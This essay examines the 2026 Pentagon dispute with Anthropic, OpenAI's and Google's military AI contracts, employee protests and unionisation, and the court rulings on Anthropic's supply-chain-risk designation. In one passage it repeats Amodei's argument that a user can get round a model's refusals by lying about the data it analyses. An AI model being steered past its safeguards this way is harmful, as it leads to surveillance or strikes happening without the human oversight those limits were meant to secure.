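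Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he objected that the law wasn't written with AI in mind. American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers. Few analysts have time to compile a profile of one person's purchases, movements and contacts, but a model could do it for millions of people, and a contract term allowing any lawful use would permit that.

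The government objected mainly to a private company having a say in military decisions. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time, which he saw as asking a supplier for permission during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Nobody has established what the executive asked, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

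The principle behind the complaint is serious. A commander can't wait while a company interprets its own terms, and voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But the offered exceptions would have loosened the limits, since without them the Pentagon could not have used Claude for those purposes at all. The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

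At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies, or perhaps compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. The threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

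### OpenAI signs

As the dispute came to a head, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which drew nearly 900 signatures. They urged their leaders not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was making each company fear that another would give in, a tactic that works only while the companies don't know where the others stand. This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, with companies in place of employees, because each may refuse only if enough others do.

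OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and accepted the any-lawful-use term. It said its contract made clear that domestic surveillance was already illegal, and that a "safety layer" of technical checks would reinforce this. Critics pointed out that the government has often considered it legal to buy and analyse data about Americans.

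Staff and customers protested, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The following Monday, OpenAI announced a revised contract with new clauses that forbade deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers, and barred intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the models. Lawyers and some employees still worried about the word "deliberate", because an agency may collect Americans' data incidentally while watching foreigners. Two days after the revision, an OpenAI policy official said the company and the Pentagon were still negotiating the terms of the safeguards.

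The changes weren't enough for Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics since November 2024. She resigned, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about procedure. OpenAI heard its staff's objections only after reaching an agreement, which it then rewrote. If it had shown employees the surveillance clause a week earlier, they would probably have found the same gap.

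### A memo for 2,000 people

Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word memo on 27 February, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. The Information published it on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarises it at length.

Part of the memo gave employees what they needed to judge their company's decision. Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused because the phrase covered exactly the kind of surveillance it feared most. He also explained why he considered OpenAI's safety layer about 80% "safety theater". A model can't determine whether a person is approving each strike or whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, and a user can often get round its refusals by lying about the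 data. Outsiders can check this technical argument. It also applies to some extent to Anthropic, whose own limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

Amodei also wrote that OpenAI had accepted the deal because it cared about placating its employees, while Anthropic cared about preventing abuse. He called OpenAI's staff "sort of a gullible bunch" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its limits.

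Amodei was in a poor position to know why OpenAI signed. He based his theory that it wanted to placate its staff partly on a sales pitch from Palantir, a defence software company, which had offered both labs a tool for blocking certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's real problem was unhappy staff who needed placating. But according to a person familiar with OpenAI's plans, OpenAI wasn't working with Palantir on its Pentagon contract. OpenAI's quick revision after its employees complained shows that it cared what they thought, which fits his theory, but it fits equally well with the company having learned from them that the surveillance clause was weak. Many of the people he called gullible had also signed letters supporting Anthropic's limits.

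Altman gave his staff a different reason for signing, saying that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome. One of its policy officials said the company was working to get the supply-chain label on Anthropic removed. Altman seemed to answer the memo indirectly when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. Neither man's account of OpenAI's motives can be checked without its internal records.

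Amodei can't easily be as unfiltered as he wants to be with more than 2,000 readers. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if each of 2,000 people has a 99.9% chance of keeping a memo private, the chance that all of them do is only about 14%. Amodei also wrote partly with outsiders in mind, since he closed by discussing how to stop OpenAI's employees from believing Altman. A chief executive who is negotiating has to assume that the other side will read whatever he sends to the whole company.

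Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, the day before the memo became public, so the leak did not cause it. The leak may have hurt the talks still under way. On the morning of 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close", and within about two days he announced that there was no active negotiation. But Anthropic also received formal notice of the designation on 4 March, which could have ended the talks even without the leak. The government's lawyers later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust the company.

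On 5 March Amodei apologised "for the tone" of the memo, which he said he had written within hours of a chaotic series of announcements. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He didn't say which claims he still believed, so a reader can't tell whether he had withdrawn the accusation about OpenAI's motives or only regretted its wording. He could have been just as frank about the deleted phrase and the weaknesses of the safety layer, and kept his theories about OpenAI for a conversation with a few colleagues. The leaked memo would then have mostly strengthened his case.

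Amodei's staff also limited what he could concede. Reuters reported that some investors blamed his ego and lack of diplomacy for the dispute. One person briefed on the matter added that he could no longer back down without alienating employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. This constraint also gave the Pentagon reason to believe that he meant his refusal.

### Google's classified deal

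In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". News of the deal leaked shortly before it was final, and close to 600 employees signed an open letter against it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote afterwards that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

The contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. The contract also gives Google no right to veto uses and commits it to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, concluded that if a filter prevented the Pentagon from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it.

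| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's revised contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military and intelligence uses | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance forbidden | Deliberate surveillance forbidden, even with bought data | Discouraged |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Discouraged without appropriate human oversight |
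| Safety filters | No way to change a model after delivery | No known duty to remove them | Google must adjust them on request |

OpenAI's rule on weapons depends partly on a Pentagon policy that Hegseth can change by himself, as Amodei pointed out in his memo. Bullock also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undermine the ones in the table.

Google's management defended the deal in a memo to staff, saying that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Management could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried legal and business risks. According to a DeepMind researcher, another internal memo discussed responsible AI and military partnerships without acknowledging the agreement. The researcher felt that Google had made the deal "in the dark".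 The researcher didn't expect Gemini to steer drones soon, because such models are too large and slow, but worried that the contract would set a pattern for more capable models and that the company would find it hard to tighten the terms later.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, thinks layoffs and Google's closing of internal forums have made employees harder to organise. Consistent with her view, signatories make up about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 employees at Google's parent company now, even counting the 1,000 who had signed by early May, compared with nearly 5% of about 85,000 in early 2018. But OpenAI's employees helped to change a Pentagon contract in three days that same spring, so tech workers in general had not lost their influence. OpenAI had announced its deal, and its customers were angry too, whereas many people at Google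 didn't know there was anything to protest.

Google had also changed its principles in February 2025, 14 months before it signed, when it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its public website. Its leaders had therefore decided that such work was acceptable well before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Competition and a new administration could both have influenced their decision.

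Competition explains less than it seems to, because Google also had rivals willing to do the work in 2018 and still gave up Maven. Rivals' decisions may have become more useful to management in answering its critics, since by April 2026 management could say that nearly everyone else had signed.

The biggest difference between 2018 and 2026 was government pressure. The Pentagon did nothing to Google in 2018 comparable to what it did to Anthropic in 2026, and Hegseth's January order required any new AI contract to contain the any-lawful-use term. Google signed less than two months after Anthropic's designation. But pressure doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which had obtained a binding clause on surveillance from the same government a few weeks earlier. Google either didn't ask for such a clause or asked and gave up.

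The government's demands most likely determined the main term. Google's leaders had already dropped their old promise, and they probably saw little reason to fight for exceptions when the employees who wanted them were too few or too late to insist. Records of what Google asked for would test this explanation. The comparison with Maven is slightly unfair to the 2026 protesters, because in 2018 Google could decline a renewal and had more than a year to decide. The decision on whether to renew the classified contract will be a closer comparison.

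### A union at DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's London staff tried to regain influence through a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed a bid for recognition. In early May the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff and gave it ten working days to agree or accept mediation. The CWU said it would be the first union at a frontier AI lab. Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that there had been no vote to unionise, meaning a vote among all the staff concerned.

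The workers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old promise. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher said staff could have influence by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth, and hoped a union could win a seat on the committees that review AI products, or even on the parent company's board. The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

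British law would help the unions less than they may hope. If an employer refuses recognition, a union with enough support can obtain it through a public body, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could recognise the unions and still refuse to discuss its Pentagon contract. The law also protects strikes only if they are mainly about matters such as terms of employment. A demand for the right to refuse work fits that description better than a demand to cancel a contract, so the unions might get further with it.

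That right would be less useful than it was in 2018, though. An engineer could refuse to work on Maven because it was a separate project, but Gemini is one general-purpose model, so someone who improves its reasoning for schools also improves it for the Pentagon. An employee who objects to that would have to stop working on the company's main product altogether. By October some DeepMind staff had left the company, including Liguori and Kirsch, whose contracts forbade them to criticise Google even after leaving.

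### The California ruling

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, each with its own process for challenges in court, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. They warned that punishing the company would discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best.

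In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To show retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

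Lin found much of her evidence in the government's own justification, a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk partly because it was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the company's restrictions for two years and had given it a Top Secret clearance in that time. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public, and Michael was still negotiating a contract after the designation. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery.

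The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin replied that the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, so accepting the term wouldn't have protected the company either. She also ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under this law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and had denied the company a fair hearing. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

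### The appeal court ruling

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States had by then gone to war with Iran, and the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

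This law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, which all suggest hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read it as simply arranging or controlling something skilfully. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that this would happen again. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought that whether the law applies depends on what a company does, not why.

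Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to target people who subvert systems by deception. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry group, had backed Anthropic in the case.

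The judges also disagreed with Lin about the cause of the designation. They accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected and that the designation had harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the statements and the designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

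Anthropic probably lost the contract because it refused the term, and its public defence of the refusal probably made the punishment harsher. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the term and, as far as the record shows, did not ask it to stop talking, which suggests that a quiet refusal would also have had consequences. But a customer who can't agree terms normally buys elsewhere, and neither the refusal nor the risk explains why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, or why he and the president denounced its ideology.

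Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote.

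In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, though other agencies may use it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection could now be a supply chain risk. Under the appeal court's reasoning, refusing a contract term can be enough for that designation, so a lab that wants its own limits in a Pentagon contract gains little by objecting in private. Objecting publicly at least lets its employees, customers and other labs know what it refused and why.
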